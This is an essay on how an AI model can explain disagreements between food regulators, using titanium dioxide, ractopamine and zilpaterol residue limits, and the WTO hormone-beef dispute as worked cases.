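In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), Richard Rudner made the classic argument that scientists make judgments about what matters as part of their work. Evidence never proves a scientific hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner compared a claim that a drug contains no lethal amount of a toxic ingredient with a claim that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. We would want far better evidence for the claim about the drug, because people could die if it were false.

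The titanium dioxide dispute follows the same pattern. The Committee on Mutagenicity's *Statement on the COM assessment of in vitro and in vivo genotoxicity* (2024), from another panel of British advisers, found little evidence that the pigment damages DNA. The two best animal studies were negative, and weaker ones split four to five. But the committee wrote that a definitive assessment was difficult because no high-quality study had properly tested E171 itself. EFSA's panel said it could not rule out the danger. Both statements can be true, but EFSA treated the remaining doubt as a reason to stop calling the pigment safe, and the British did not.

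Deciding whether to ban E171 involves values as well as evidence. Leaving it in sweets exposes millions of children to harm if it does damage DNA, while a ban costs manufacturers money, makes some food less white and frightens people needlessly if it doesn't. IFST's *EFSA updated scientific opinion on Titanium dioxide (E171)* reports that the European Parliament wanted a ban because the additive is only cosmetic, so little would be lost by removing it. British advisers worried more about false alarm, and FSANZ quotes their description of EFSA's conclusion as "highly risk adverse based on the weak evidence available". Health Canada acknowledged gaps in the data but thought them "not significant enough to warrant a more precautionary approach".

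Even within the EU, the rules for titanium dioxide depend on the product. The regulation that banned the pigment in food still allowed it in medicines for the time being, because a sudden ban could have caused shortages. The uncertainty about whether it damages DNA applied to both uses, but running short of a medicine is worse than selling sweets that are less white.

Replying to Rudner, Richard Jeffrey argued in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956) that scientists needn't accept or reject hypotheses. They can report how probable a hypothesis is and leave the decision to whoever has to act. Jeffrey's example was a batch of polio vaccine that may contain live virus. A doctor deciding whether to inoculate a child and a vet deciding whether to inoculate a monkey face different stakes, so one verdict of "safe enough" won't suit both, but both can use the same probability.

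Codex's separation of risk assessment from risk management is based on much the same idea. A WHO official reminded the Joint FAO/WHO Expert Committee on Food Additives of this separation at the start of its meeting on titanium dioxide.

Rudner anticipated this reply and answered that a scientist who reports a probability has already accepted the hypothesis that it is the right one. I don't find that decisive, since one can report a number while remaining unsure of it. Heather Douglas made a more practical objection in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), arguing that scientists make these judgments long before they have a probability to report. Her main case was dioxin, a toxic industrial by-product. Pathologists who examined the same slides of rat liver at different times counted different numbers of tumours. Whoever classifies the borderline slides will raise more false alarms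 by tending to call them cancerous, and miss more real tumours by tending not to.

Assessors made similar choices about titanium dioxide. To estimate how much mice absorb, Younes and colleagues "adopted a conservative approach" and counted all the titanium found in the colon as absorbed. The Committee on Toxicity took the highest dose that had not harmed rats, 1,000 milligrams per kilogram a day, and divided it by the customary safety factor of 100 to get a guidance value of 10. It estimated that the children and adolescents who eat the most pigment consume 1.3 to 2.6 times that value. The committee still thought a risk unlikely, because it had assumed that every food in the relevant categories contained the pigment at the maximum reported level. These choices are defensible, but another panel could have made them differently, and each one makes the result more or less cautious.

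So Jeffrey's reply describes a goal that assessors only partly achieve. None of the five reviews gives a probability that eating E171 damages human DNA. A model can't report a number that nobody has calculated, and it shouldn't make one up. It can instead explain what the doubt is about and how the authorities responded to it. The user can then decide for herself, and she can give up white icing more easily than a government can ban it.

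### Aims other than safety

Some food rules protect something other than the person eating. In 1993, the FDA approved a synthetic version of bovine somatotropin, a hormone that makes cows give more milk. Canada refused to approve it in 1999, and the EU banned its use from 2000. Both decisions were mainly meant to protect cows rather than people who drink milk. Canada's expert panel on human safety found no significant risk from the milk, while its veterinary panel found that treated cows had more udder infections and went lame more often. The EU likewise based its ban on animal health and welfare.

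The motives were somewhat mixed. Another EU scientific committee had raised concerns about a growth factor in the milk, and opponents of the hormone also feared for small dairy farms. Rules often combine health with other aims, as the European ban on hormone-treated beef did. A rule can have an aim besides safety without being dishonest, although governments sometimes use safety merely as a pretext for keeping out foreign competition. The EU was open about its concern for the cows, but in public discussion people tend to take "banned in Europe" to mean "unsafe".

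Tradition can also make a rule looser. France allows the sale of young Camembert made from raw milk, but the United States requires raw-milk cheese to age for at least 60 days. French officials know that raw milk can carry dangerous bacteria, but they accept some of that risk because many French people value the cheese. They advise pregnant women and young children to avoid it, and a pregnant woman who asks about Camembert needs that warning in either country.

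### Telling the causes apart

A model can't tell from the verdicts alone why regulators disagree, because the same verdict can be reached for different reasons. To find those reasons, it usually has to retrieve each authority's assessment and the text of the rule.

A model could start by checking whether the authorities are talking about the same thing. If the American regulator would give the European advice about a European egg, the disagreement comes from local conditions. The model should then find out which conditions apply to the user, or state the condition in its answer ("if the eggs were washed..."). Presenting the disagreement as a controversy among experts would only confuse the user.

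If the food and the exposure are the same, the next step is to check whether the authorities make incompatible claims about what the food does in the body or rely on different studies. Either suggests that they disagree about the evidence. A model should then give the same account in every country, including which experiments the authorities disagree about and which side looks stronger, if either does. For E171, it could reasonably say that later reviews found harm from normal diets unlikely and that EFSA could not exclude damage to DNA. Whether a shop may sell E171 is a separate question that depends on the shop's location.

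Sometimes the authorities describe the evidence in nearly the same words and still reach opposite verdicts. They probably differ in their tolerance for error, and reporting more of the science won't settle that for the user. She needs to know what remains uncertain, how serious the harm would be, and what she would give up by avoiding the food. A model can also tell her how to avoid it, and warn her that an American ingredients label may list titanium dioxide only as "artificial color" or "color added".

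A rule has an aim other than food safety if it would stand even after the food was proven harmless to eat, as a ban that protects cows would. A model should report such a rule and its purpose to anyone it binds, but should not cite it as evidence that the food is dangerous. Someone who asks whether a milk is safe might also care how the cow was treated, and she can't act on that concern if the model presents a welfare rule as a health warning.

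Authorities disagree about titanium dioxide both because they differ on which experiments count and because they differ on how much doubt to accept. A model can explain both causes, say which part of the dispute further experiments could settle, and let the user decide how much doubt she will accept for whiter icing.

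## Could a model simply use the international standard?

A model could avoid most of the work of tracing a disagreement to its cause by giving everyone the limits that governments adopt together through Codex. Independent experts propose these limits, and no single country sets them. Using them would probably cause little trouble for most foods, but it is harder to defend when governments are divided. Codex adopted its limit for ractopamine, for example, by 69 votes to 67.

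### How Codex makes a residue limit

The Codex Committee on Residues of Veterinary Drugs in Foods, a specialist committee of governments, first nominates drugs for JECFA to assess. JECFA's experts find the highest dose that had no effect and divide it by a safety factor to get the acceptable daily intake (ADI). They then recommend a maximum residue limit for each edible tissue.

For ractopamine, the experts started from the small human study. According to FAO, the highest dose with no acute effect on the heart was 67 micrograms per kilogram of body weight, or about 4 milligrams for a 60-kilogram adult. The experts divided the 67 micrograms by 50, using a factor of 10 for differences between people and a factor of 5 to protect sensitive individuals and allow for the small number of volunteers. This gave 1.34, which they rounded down to 1 microgram per kilogram a day. The limit for a 60-kilogram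 adult is therefore 60 micrograms a day.

The residue limits come from measurements of pigs, not from those 60 micrograms. MacNeil and Soback, in *Ractopamine Hydrochloride*, their draft for JECFA's 2004 meeting, pooled results for pigs on the highest recommended dose, slaughtered 12 hours after their last medicated feed. For liver and kidney, they took the average residue and added three standard deviations, so that nearly every correctly treated pig would pass. For muscle and fat, which held very little of the drug, they set the limits at twice the smallest amount a laboratory could reliably measure. After setting the limits, they checked that a person eating meat at all of them would stay within the ADI.

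So a pork chop that exceeds the Codex limit suggests that a farmer misused the drug, but the chop isn't necessarily dangerous, and a model would be wrong to treat the limit as the point where meat becomes unsafe. Codex also sets the limits on the assumption that farmers follow the drug's instructions. JECFA's secretariat told the Commission in 2011 that it could not consider residues from misuse and that control was up to governments, according to the meeting report reposted by the University of Reading (2011). If China is worried that its farmers will misuse the drug, a Codex limit helps only if inspectors can test enough meat to enforce it.

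JECFA's recommendation then goes through a procedure that the Codex Alimentarius Commission's *How does Codex elaborate standards?* describes as eight steps with two rounds of comments:

1. The Commission decides to develop a standard.
2. The secretariat obtains a draft, which for a drug residue is JECFA's recommendation.
3. Governments and observers comment.
4. The specialist committee considers the comments.
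5. The Commission adopts the text as a draft.
6. Governments and observers comment again.
7. The committee considers the draft again.
8. The Commission adopts the final standard.

The Commission can skip the second round. If members disagree about skipping it, a vote to do so needs a two-thirds majority, as the Commission's chair, Wearne (2022), explained in a letter to them. Final adoption needs only a simple majority, but the rules require every effort to reach consensus first. (Codex has since updated the text of these procedures in its *Procedural Manual 31st Edition* (2026).)

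### What the ractopamine limits allow

JECFA checks its limits against a deliberately generous daily diet of 300 grams of muscle, 100 of liver, 50 of kidney and 50 of fat. The table shows how much ractopamine a person eating this diet would take in if every item contained the maximum Codex allows.

| Tissue | Eaten per day (g) | Codex limit (µg/kg) | Measured drug (µg) | Multiplier | Total residue (µg) |
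|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muscle | 300 | 10 | 3.0 | 1 | 3.0 |
| Liver | 100 | 40 | 4.0 | 5 | 20.0 |
| Kidney | 50 | 90 | 4.5 | 6 | 27.0 |
| Fat | 50 | 10 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| **Total** | **500** | | **12.0** | | **50.5** |

The measured drug comes to 12 micrograms, a fifth of the 60 allowed by the ADI. But the standard test detects only unchanged ractopamine, and most of the residue in the liver and kidney consists of substances the animal's body has made from it. JECFA counts these toward the ADI too. MacNeil and Soback took their multipliers from cattle because those gave the more cautious result, and they raise the total to 50.5 micrograms, or 84% of the ADI. A model that worked out the exposure from the published limits alone would underestimate it by a factor of about four.

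Nobody is likely to eat meat with residues at the limit every day, though. In 2006, JECFA estimated an intake of 9 micrograms using typical residues instead of maximum ones.

### Five years of deadlock

The specialist committee sent the limits to the Commission in 2007, over the objection of the EU, whose law did not allow beta-agonists for growth promotion. Food Safety News' *Codex Adopts Ractopamine Limits for Beef and Pork* says the limits were held at Step 8 from 2008, but the American delegation's report dates the hold from 2010. Meanwhile, EFSA criticised the human study, and China submitted its own residue data, which JECFA reviewed without changing its recommendation.

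In 2010 the Commission's chair set up a group of eleven members, including the United States, the EU and China, to look for a compromise, but they didn't find one. When the United States asked for a vote in July 2011, delegations couldn't agree on whether they had tried hard enough to reach consensus, so they first had to vote on whether to hold it. *Testing the Limits of Global Food Governance* (Alemanno and Capodieci, 2012) reports that delegations chose by 64 to 54 to hold this first vote by secret ballot, and then decided by 68 to 59 not to vote on the limits that year.

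A year later Ghana requested a vote. USDA's *Delegate's Report, 35th Session of the Codex Alimentarius Commission* (2012) records that members chose a secret ballot by 92 to 41, agreed to proceed by 68 to 64, and adopted the limits by 69 to 67. If one delegation had switched from yes to no, the final vote would have been a tie. WHO's *UN food safety body sets limits on veterinary growth promoting drug* (2012) reports seven abstentions.

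A narrow majority of countries supported the limits, but those countries did not represent most of the people who eat pork. In the 2011 debate, delegates had pointed out that China and the EU, which both opposed the limits, accounted for about 70% of the world's pork production and more than 70% of its consumption.

The vote did not change the evidence about effects on the human heart. If Codex had rejected the limits, a model that relied on Codex would have had no number to give, but JECFA's assessment would have been just as strong. A model should therefore cite JECFA on whether the residues are likely to cause harm and Codex on what governments adopted. Saying "Codex found it safe" confuses the scientific assessment with the vote and omits the 67 votes against the limits.

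### Objections to the limits

The EU relied on EFSA's criticism of the study of six volunteers. JECFA had applied an extra factor of 5 to allow for the small sample, but EFSA's panel objected that with so many uncertainties "more or less arbitrary estimations prevail". The European Medicines Agency's veterinary committee supported the panel. The panel also wanted laboratories to count some of the drug's by-products along with the drug itself, which would remove part of the correction in the table.

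JECFA's secretariat replied that EFSA had reviewed only the published evaluation and not the original data. That is a fair criticism of EFSA's method, but six is a small sample regardless of what the original data show. The secretariat's better reply was that studies in monkeys supported the same ADI. This reply appears in *EU Opposition to Maximum Residue Levels (MRLs) for Ractopamine in Codex*, a paper from the American Institute in Taiwan, which represents American interests in Taipei. The monkey studies make the ADI more credible, but JECFA and EFSA seem to differ mainly on how much certainty to demand.

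China's delegation objected that lung, stomach, intestine and other organs are an important part of most people's diet in Asia, whereas the only organs in JECFA's standard diet are liver and kidney. China had three laboratories feed ractopamine to different breeds of pig for 30 days. Their studies were also a useful check on the original evidence, much of which came from Eli Lilly, the drug's manufacturer. When JECFA's experts put the results on a comparable basis, drug levels in the livers matched those in the earlier studies, but levels in the kidneys were much higher.

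Even so, intake from the standard diet stayed within the ADI. Residues in the Wuhan study, which were the highest in muscle, liver and kidney, implied an intake of about 31 micrograms a day, and those in the other two studies implied about 15. Replacing the liver and kidney in the diet with 200 grams of kidney, roughly what the heaviest eaters in a Chinese survey consumed, raised the Wuhan figure to about 61 micrograms. When the experts simulated 80 years of daily meals, intake exceeded the ADI on fewer than 2% of days with the standard diet and on about half of days with the kidney diet.

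Lung was the bigger problem. In the Beijing study a typical lung held 313 micrograms per kilogram, so a 300-gram portion would contain about 94 micrograms, more than one and a half times the ADI. The experts concluded that the recommended limits were sound for muscle, liver, kidney and fat, but that lung might need "specific risk management measures". Codex did not adopt a limit for lung in 2012.

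Supporters of the limits answered, correctly, that lung was outside their scope, but this did not address the exposure of people who eat it. JECFA's secretary told the Commission in 2011 that people generally eat lung instead of other meat, and that the estimated exposure did not indicate a health concern. That is hard to reconcile with the 2010 figures, in which the portion of lung alone exceeds the ADI. The portion isn't necessarily harmful, because 94 micrograms is less than a fortieth of the dose that had no effect on the volunteers. But it uses up part of the safety margin meant for people more sensitive than those volunteers.

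The remaining objection was that the vote was really about trade. Codex's 1995 vote on growth hormones for cattle had been similarly bitter, and exporters valued a Codex limit because it could help them in WTO disputes. Michael Hansen of Consumers International, a federation of consumer groups, said after the ractopamine vote that "trade concerns are trumping science". The American side also accused its opponents of acting on grounds other than science. USDA's report attributed the opposition mainly to "non-scientific issues related to consumer concerns", and the American Institute in Taiwan pointed out that the EU had banned beta-agonists for growth promotion in 1996, long before EFSA criticised the human study.

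Both accusations are plausible, since the United States had pork and beef to sell and the EU had a law to defend. But having a motive to reach a conclusion doesn't make the conclusion wrong. JECFA set the ADI in 2004, eight years before the vote, and EFSA's point about the number of volunteers would be just as valid if the EU had no ban. Because the ballot was secret, nobody can check how each government voted or what its reasons were.

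### What governments did afterwards

The EU did not change its law on ractopamine, and China kept its ban. The European Commission's *Statement by the EU on ractopamine* (2012) cited outstanding safety concerns and said that China, Russia, India and others would also keep their positions. In October the Council of the European Union (2012) formally regretted that the majority had been "merely two votes".

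Taiwan, however, announced planned limits for ractopamine in imported beef in August 2012, weeks after the vote, along with rules on labelling the meat's origin. Its limits for pork came only in 2020, and some were stricter than Codex's.

So a model that had applied the new international standard to every user from July 2012 would have been wrong about the law in Lyon and Chengdu ever since. In Taipei, it would have been wrong about pork for years and partly right after that.

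### Zilpaterol: agreeing on the science and voting anyway

Zilpaterol is another beta-agonist, used to make cattle grow faster. The EU and others argued against even asking JECFA to assess it for Codex. According to USDA's 2012 report, they said an assessment would waste time because the EU would block consensus on any limits. The Codex Commission sent zilpaterol to JECFA anyway.

By the time the limits reached a final vote in November 2023, almost nobody disputed the risk assessment. USDA's *Report of the United States Delegate to the 46th Session* (2023) says members reconfirmed JECFA's work as a robust basis for limits in cattle muscle, liver and kidney. Thailand accepted it for those tissues but worried about people who eat other offal, much as China had with ractopamine. Members then adopted the limits by 88 votes to 49, with 11 abstentions. China, the EU and Russia were among the opponents.

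Much of this disagreement was about policy. The United Arab Emirates, for example, told the meeting that it prohibited growth promoters and intended to ban imports of meat containing them. Leprêtre (2024), a food standards specialist, writes that several developing countries wanted Codex limits even though they might not allow the drug themselves, because the limits would help them check imported meat.

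The United Kingdom tried to avoid a vote by proposing a footnote saying that trade in the meat should happen only where both countries agreed to it. China showed interest. The United States and many others objected that the footnote would devalue the standard and was unnecessary because Codex standards are voluntary. After the footnote failed, the UK said it would abstain from acceptance.

The Codex Alimentarius Commission's *Statements of Principle Concerning the Role of Science* say that Codex shall base its standards on sound scientific analysis and will also consider "other legitimate factors" relevant to consumers' health and fair trade. If members agree on how much health protection is necessary but disagree on other considerations, those who object may abstain from accepting the standard without necessarily preventing its adoption.

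This fits zilpaterol fairly well but ractopamine badly, because the EU said ractopamine's safety was still an open question. Codex had been drafting guidance on how to apply the principles, but in 2023 members paused that work until its meeting chairs had more experience.

Under the criteria attached to the principles, Codex should take an "other factor" into account only if it is acceptable worldwide, or across a region for a regional standard. This is reasonable for a body that writes one standard for everyone, but it tends to exclude a country's particular objection to growth promoters. A model that uses Codex as its default would leave out the same concerns without telling the user. A user who dislikes the idea of drugging healthy animals would learn that the residue is within the limit, but nothing about the countries that share her objection.

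### How far countries follow Codex

WHO says that Codex standards are a basis for national law "in many cases," but doesn't say how many. In an older manual hosted by FAO, Codex invites governments to report how they use each standard, but the resulting record may be incomplete. A country's membership in Codex or vote for a standard doesn't reliably show how it uses that standard.

The figures for ractopamine suggest that many countries voted for the international standard without allowing the drug themselves. USTR (2011), the American trade office, counted 26 countries that had approved the drug, including the United States. Alemanno and Capodieci put the number that permitted residues at 27. Codex had 184 member countries at the time. Even if all 27 voted for the limits, at least 42 of the 69 votes in favour came from other countries.

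The United States doesn't use the Codex limits. In 2025, the Code of Federal Regulations still allowed 50 micrograms per kilogram in pork muscle and 150 in pork liver, compared with 10 and 40 under Codex. If a model told a user in Chicago only that her pork might exceed the Codex limit, she would probably worry more than she should, because JECFA based that limit on what laboratories could measure.

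The Codex standard on food additives has a more direct effect in some countries because their laws refer to it, so changes apply there once Codex publishes them. Other countries have to amend their own law first, which Leprêtre says can take months or years. So a model can't infer from a new Codex text that any particular country has adopted it.

### Using Codex as a default

Ractopamine and zilpaterol are exceptions. The session that voted on zilpaterol also adopted 426 limits for pesticide residues without a vote, although the EU and a few other members recorded reservations to some of them. In July 2026 members again adopted every standard put to them, with a few reservations, according to Tomorrow's Food and Feed's *Main Outcome of the 49th meeting of the Codex Alimentarius Commission*. If the user's country has no rule on an ordinary residue, a model can sensibly give the Codex limit,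 as long as it says where the limit comes from. That is likely to be a better answer than an FDA limit chosen only because the FDA appears more often in the training text.

Codex is least useful where governments disagree most. It may have no standard, as with bovine somatotropin, a hormone used to increase milk production in cows. JECFA decided in 1998 that the hormone needed no numerical residue limit, but in 2012 the draft standard was still awaiting final adoption (Step 8), as it had been since 1995. Codex may also have a standard that many governments reject. A model that gives only the Codex limit then sides with the majority that adopted it.

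Codex also can't answer a legal question. It doesn't decide whether farmers may use a drug, as UN News notes in *UN food safety body sets limits on veterinary drug*.

JECFA's safety assessment is usually more informative than the limit based on it, because it includes the doses, the assumed diet and the uncertainties. A model asked about ractopamine could say that JECFA considers the permitted residues safe on its standard diet, that EFSA considers the human study too small to establish any safe intake, and that governments adopted the limits by a two-vote margin. If the user mentions that she often eats pig's lung, the model should add that the Codex limits don't cover it, and that in two of the three Chinese studies a large daily portion would have exceeded the ADI.

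## What did the WTO settle in the hormone beef dispute?

Codex limits are voluntary, but a government that rejects one may have to defend its own rule at the World Trade Organization (WTO). The EU had to defend its ban on beef from cattle treated with growth hormones, in a dispute with the United States and Canada that ran for more than a decade. No WTO tribunal ever decided whether the beef was safe to eat, but the EU lost in 1998. It kept its ban despite trade sanctions.

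### Six hormones and a ban

American ranchers commonly give cattle an implant behind the ear that releases growth-promoting hormones. The dispute concerned six hormones. Oestradiol-17β, progesterone and testosterone occur naturally in cattle and people, while trenbolone acetate, zeranol and melengestrol acetate (MGA) are synthetic. According to *The European Union's Ban on Hormone-Treated Meat*, a Congressional Research Service briefing for the US Congress, the American agencies that regulate the implants consider the hormones in the meat to have no significant physiological effect on people.

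Some of the European anxiety goes back to diethylstilbestrol (DES), a synthetic oestrogen that caused vaginal cancers in the daughters of women who had taken it as a medicine. The USDA Foreign Agricultural Service recounts several scandals in Italy, between about 1965 and 1981, over DES in baby food made from veal. DES was not one of the six hormones, and a medicinal dose is far larger than a trace in meat, but the scandals gave parents reason to distrust both farmers and inspectors.

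The EU restricted hormones in 1981 but let member states keep allowing five of the six for growth promotion while experts studied them. Four or five states did so, and these differences hindered the beef trade within Europe. Ministers agreed a full ban in 1985. The EU's court annulled it on procedural grounds in February 1988, and ministers passed it again two weeks later. The ban on imports took full effect in 1989, according to European Sources Online's *The U.S.-EU Beef Hormone Dispute*. Vets may still use some hormones for medical or breeding purposes.

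### The 1995 Codex vote

The SPS Agreement, the WTO treaty on food safety, came into force in January 1995. That July, at a Codex session in Rome, governments considered residue limits for the five hormones other than MGA (Codex Alimentarius Commission, 1995). The EU wanted to wait for a scientific conference it was organising for later that year.

Spain, speaking for the EU, moved to adjourn the debate and lost by 28 votes to 31, with 5 abstentions. The United States then asked for a secret ballot. According to the Codex Alimentarius Commission, members adopted the limits by 33 votes to 29, with 7 abstentions, so fewer than half of the 69 members taking part voted in favour. The European observer protested that a secret ballot contradicted Codex's decision to be more transparent and cast doubt on the value of its standards.

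The vote on adjournment was by roll call, so it shows which governments wanted a delay. China voted with the United States, although it later opposed the limits for ractopamine. Britain disliked the ban but voted with the EU. The Independent reported that when European agriculture ministers decided to keep the ban, Britain alone argued for letting farmers use hormones that posed no risk to health.

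In October 1995 a British minister assured Parliament that the new limits were "not binding on codex member countries" (Hansard, 1995). She was right, but the United States and Canada could now cite an international standard that the EU did not follow. Both complained to the WTO, and the same three panellists heard both cases. In August 1997 the panel found that the EU had no risk assessment to support its ban and had departed from Codex without justification. It also found that the EU had drawn arbitrary distinctions between hormones and other drugs that amounted to discrimination or a disguised restriction on trade. The EU appealed these findings.

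### Three ways to treat an international standard

Appeals went to the WTO's standing tribunal, the Appellate Body, which could review the panel's legal reasoning but not make its own scientific findings. Its report, *EC Measures Concerning Meat and Meat Products (Hormones)* (1998), first corrected the panel's interpretation of countries' obligations regarding Codex standards.

The treaty requires countries to "base" their measures on international standards where these exist. The panel read this as requiring a measure to conform to the standard and give the same level of protection. The Appellate Body disagreed, partly because the treaty uses "based on" and "conform to" in different places, presumably with different meanings. It also pointed out that the panel's reading would turn Codex recommendations into binding rules, and it would not lightly assume that sovereign states had agreed to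 that. It described three options instead.

| What the country does | Its position if another country complains |
|---|---|
| Conforms to the standard by adopting all of it | The tribunal presumes that the measure is lawful, though the complainant can rebut this |
| Bases its measure on the standard by adopting some of it | No presumption either way, and the complainant must first make a case |
| Chooses a higher level of protection | It has a right to do so, but the measure must rest on a risk assessment. The complainant must still first make a case |

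For example, a country that copied all the Codex limits for ractopamine would conform to the standard. One that copied the limits for muscle and fat but set its own for kidney could probably say that its rules were based on the standard. A country that banned the drug would be choosing the third option.

The panel had treated the third option as an exception that a government must justify, but the Appellate Body called it an "autonomous right". Norway, a third party in the dispute, had given an example of such a right in which one country accepts almost no deaths from a substance, another accepts one per million people a year, and each is entitled to its choice.

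The right depends on having a risk assessment, however. The EU argued that a government with a scientific justification for stricter rules did not also need one. The Appellate Body admitted that the relevant article was "not a model of clarity" but concluded that it required a risk assessment in every case. It saw this requirement as balancing each country's freedom to choose its own level of protection.

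### What counts as a risk assessment

The Appellate Body also relaxed the panel's requirements for a risk assessment. An assessment does not have to show that a risk exceeds some minimum size. A government can rely on one made by another country or an international body, and it need not prove that its officials consulted the assessment when they wrote the rule. The assessment may also include a minority scientific view. Its results must "reasonably support" the measure.

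A risk assessment can also consider dangers that a laboratory cannot measure. The EU had argued that farmers might misuse hormones and that inspectors would struggle to catch them. The panel excluded these concerns because it classed them as risk management. The Appellate Body disagreed, noting that the treaty does not use the term "risk management" and that the relevant risk is the one people face "in the real world where people live and work and die".

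Under that part of the ruling, China's reported worry that farmers might abuse ractopamine could also count as part of a risk assessment. But China would need an assessment that examined how likely the abuse was and how much harm it might do.

### Why the EU still lost

The EU's evidence did not support its ban. Scientists advising the EU had reported on the hormones in 1982, and JECFA, the expert committee that advises Codex, had done so in 1988 and 1989. The studies that dealt specifically with growth promotion found the hormones safe for this use, in most cases on the condition that farmers followed good veterinary practice.

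The EU relied more heavily on work by the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC) and on articles by individual scientists. These showed that the hormones could in general cause cancer, but did not examine the residues left in meat from treated cattle. They established a hazard, but the treaty requires an assessment of the risk from eating the food. A chatbot makes the same mistake if it answers a question about hormone-treated beef by saying that oestrogen is a carcinogen.

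One expert advising the panel, Dr Lucier, estimated the risk from the added hormones at between zero and one in a million. The panel misread this as the risk from all the oestrogen in treated meat. The Appellate Body corrected the error but gave the estimate little weight, because Lucier had not studied hormone residues in meat himself and the studies that had examined them reached contrary conclusions.

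The EU had even less evidence on farmers' abuse of the hormones. One paper from its 1995 conference set out a framework for analysing the problem but did not investigate what happened on farms in North America or at European borders. The Appellate Body thought the paper might be the beginning of an assessment.

MGA had the least evidence of the hormones in dispute, which was not entirely the EU's fault. Codex had no standard for it, and the United States and Canada, which had approved the drug, declined to share their studies because the studies were confidential. The EU also lost on MGA because it had no assessment of its own. This seems harsh, given that the complaining countries held the most relevant data.

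The Appellate Body did, however, overturn the finding that the EU's ban was disguised protectionism, citing public fear of cancer and scandals over black-market drugs in Europe.

### Precaution and provisional bans

In its defence, the EU also invoked the precautionary principle, the idea that a government may act against a serious threat before science has established it. The EU argued that the principle had become part of general international law and should shape how the tribunal read the treaty. The United States called it an "approach" rather than a principle, and Canada thought it might one day become law.

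The Appellate Body declined to settle the legal status of the precautionary principle. It held that the principle could not excuse a government from having a risk assessment, but that the treaty already allowed for caution. Countries can choose more protection than Codex standards offer, and the Appellate Body said panels should remember that responsible governments tend to be prudent where harm could be irreversible.

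Article 5.7 of the treaty also lets a government adopt a provisional measure when there is too little evidence for a proper risk assessment. The government must base the measure on the pertinent information available, seek more, and review the measure within a reasonable time. The EU had said explicitly that it was not relying on this article for hormones.

Article 5.7 seems to suit a regulator in EFSA's position on ractopamine. But a government that invokes the article must look for better data, and it cannot keep citing a lack of evidence if it doesn't.

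### Sanctions and a second ruling

An arbitrator gave the EU until 13 May 1999 to comply. On 12 May the EU told the WTO that it could not lift the ban. Arbitrators then valued the lost trade at US$116.8 million a year for the United States and C$11.3 million a year for Canada. By early August both countries were charging duties of 100% on a range of European goods.

Meanwhile the EU commissioned 17 studies to provide the assessment it had lacked. Its scientific committee concluded in 1999 that nobody could set a safe daily intake for any of the six hormones, and stood by this in 2000 and 2002. A new directive in 2003 made the ban on oestradiol permanent and the ban on the other five provisional. The EU announced that it had complied. The United States and Canada disagreed and kept their duties, so the EU brought its own complaint to the WTO.

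Part of the new argument concerned children. JECFA had relied on older tests of how much oestradiol children produce before puberty. In 1994 a team led by Klein published a test about 100 times more sensitive, which found much lower levels. If a child makes less of the hormone than scientists had thought, the same residue in a hamburger adds proportionally more.

The panel's experts disagreed on this. Dr Sippell called the new methods a "quantum leap" and considered the existing data insufficient. Dr Boobis replied that nobody had adequately validated the test. He accepted that levels in boys were probably lower than once believed, but not as low as Klein had reported.

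The panel ruled against the EU in March 2008. It reasoned that JECFA had already assessed the hormones, so only a "critical mass" of new evidence that upset the basic science could make the evidence insufficient again. The WTO Appellate Body's *United States – Continued Suspension* (2008) rejected that test in October. It was enough for new findings to cast doubt on whether a sufficiently objective assessment was still possible, even if they did not overthrow the old science. JECFA's work counted as evidence on that point but did not settle it.

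The Appellate Body also found that the institutional affiliations of Boobis and another expert, Dr Boisseau, made it unfair to the EU for the panel to consult them. Both had taken part in JECFA's work on the hormones, and the panel was in effect asking them to judge that work.

Because of these errors, the Appellate Body overturned the panel's findings against both the permanent and the provisional bans. But the facts were in dispute and it could not investigate them, so it declared itself "unable to complete the analysis" and made no finding on whether either ban was lawful. The 1998 ruling still stood and the sanctions could continue. The Appellate Body recommended that the two sides start new proceedings without delay.

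### How quotas ended the fight

In 2009 the United States and the EU made a deal instead. The United States agreed to hold off on planned duty increases, and the EU agreed to admit more beef from untreated American cattle under a reduced-tariff quota, as CAP Reform's *Beef hormones dispute with the US* explains. Canada later settled on similar terms. Other exporters could also use the quota, and in 2019 the EU agreed to reserve 35,000 tonnes a year of it for American beef, phased in over seven years.

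The deal let both sides keep their standards, and the European ban remains in place. American ranchers who want to sell to Europe raise some cattle without hormones and sell beef from treated animals to other customers. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S.-EU Beef Hormone Dispute* (2017) still described a disagreement over the science eight years after the deal.

Hormone-treated beef keeps coming up in trade negotiations. When Switzerland gave American meat duty-free access in exchange for lower US tariffs, *Will Swiss supermarkets be inundated with cheap, hormone-filled beef* (Chandrasekhar, 2025) addressed that concern. In June 2026, the EU was close to approving a new trade deal with the United States, according to *Dittmer's Take* (Dittmer, 2026), a column for American ranchers. By August, the United States was pressing the EU to keep its promises on non-tariff trade barriers,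 but its complaint was about laws on companies' supply chains, not hormones, according to CNA's *US raises pressure on EU to 'deliver' on non-tariff trade commitments* (2026).

If the United States brought the hormone case again today, it might never get a final ruling. The Appellate Body has been unable to hear appeals since December 2019 because the United States blocked the appointment of new members and too few remained. A panel can still rule, but the losing side can keep the ruling from gaining legal force by appealing it. The EU and Canada belong to a group of WTO members that have agreed to use arbitration for appeals among themselves, but the United States has not joined.

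### Too far, or not far enough?

Environmental and consumer groups thought the WTO had gone too far. Earthjustice's *European Ban on Hormone-Treated Beef Violates World Trade Organization* objected that the panel's 1997 ruling required Europe to either adopt the Codex standard or prove that the beef was dangerous, and that food companies had extensive influence over Codex. The Appellate Body removed much of the basis for these objections in 1998, when it ruled that Codex standards were not binding, that the complaining country had to make its case first, and that a government did not need to prove any particular amount of risk.

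The complaint about Codex has held up better. Third World Network, an advocacy group based in Malaysia, writes that most negotiators of the WTO agreements believed Codex adopted its standards by consensus and were shocked to learn that it could vote. Conforming to a standard gives a government a legal advantage, whether Codex members adopted it unanimously or by four votes. But this matters less once a country that departs from the standard no longer carries a special burden of proof.

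A more serious worry is that the treaty still requires a government to justify scientifically what may be a choice about values. Europeans might not want hormones in their beef, however small the risk. Under the 1998 ruling, they can express that preference within the treaty only through a risk assessment, which may have encouraged the EU to present a public preference as a scientific finding.

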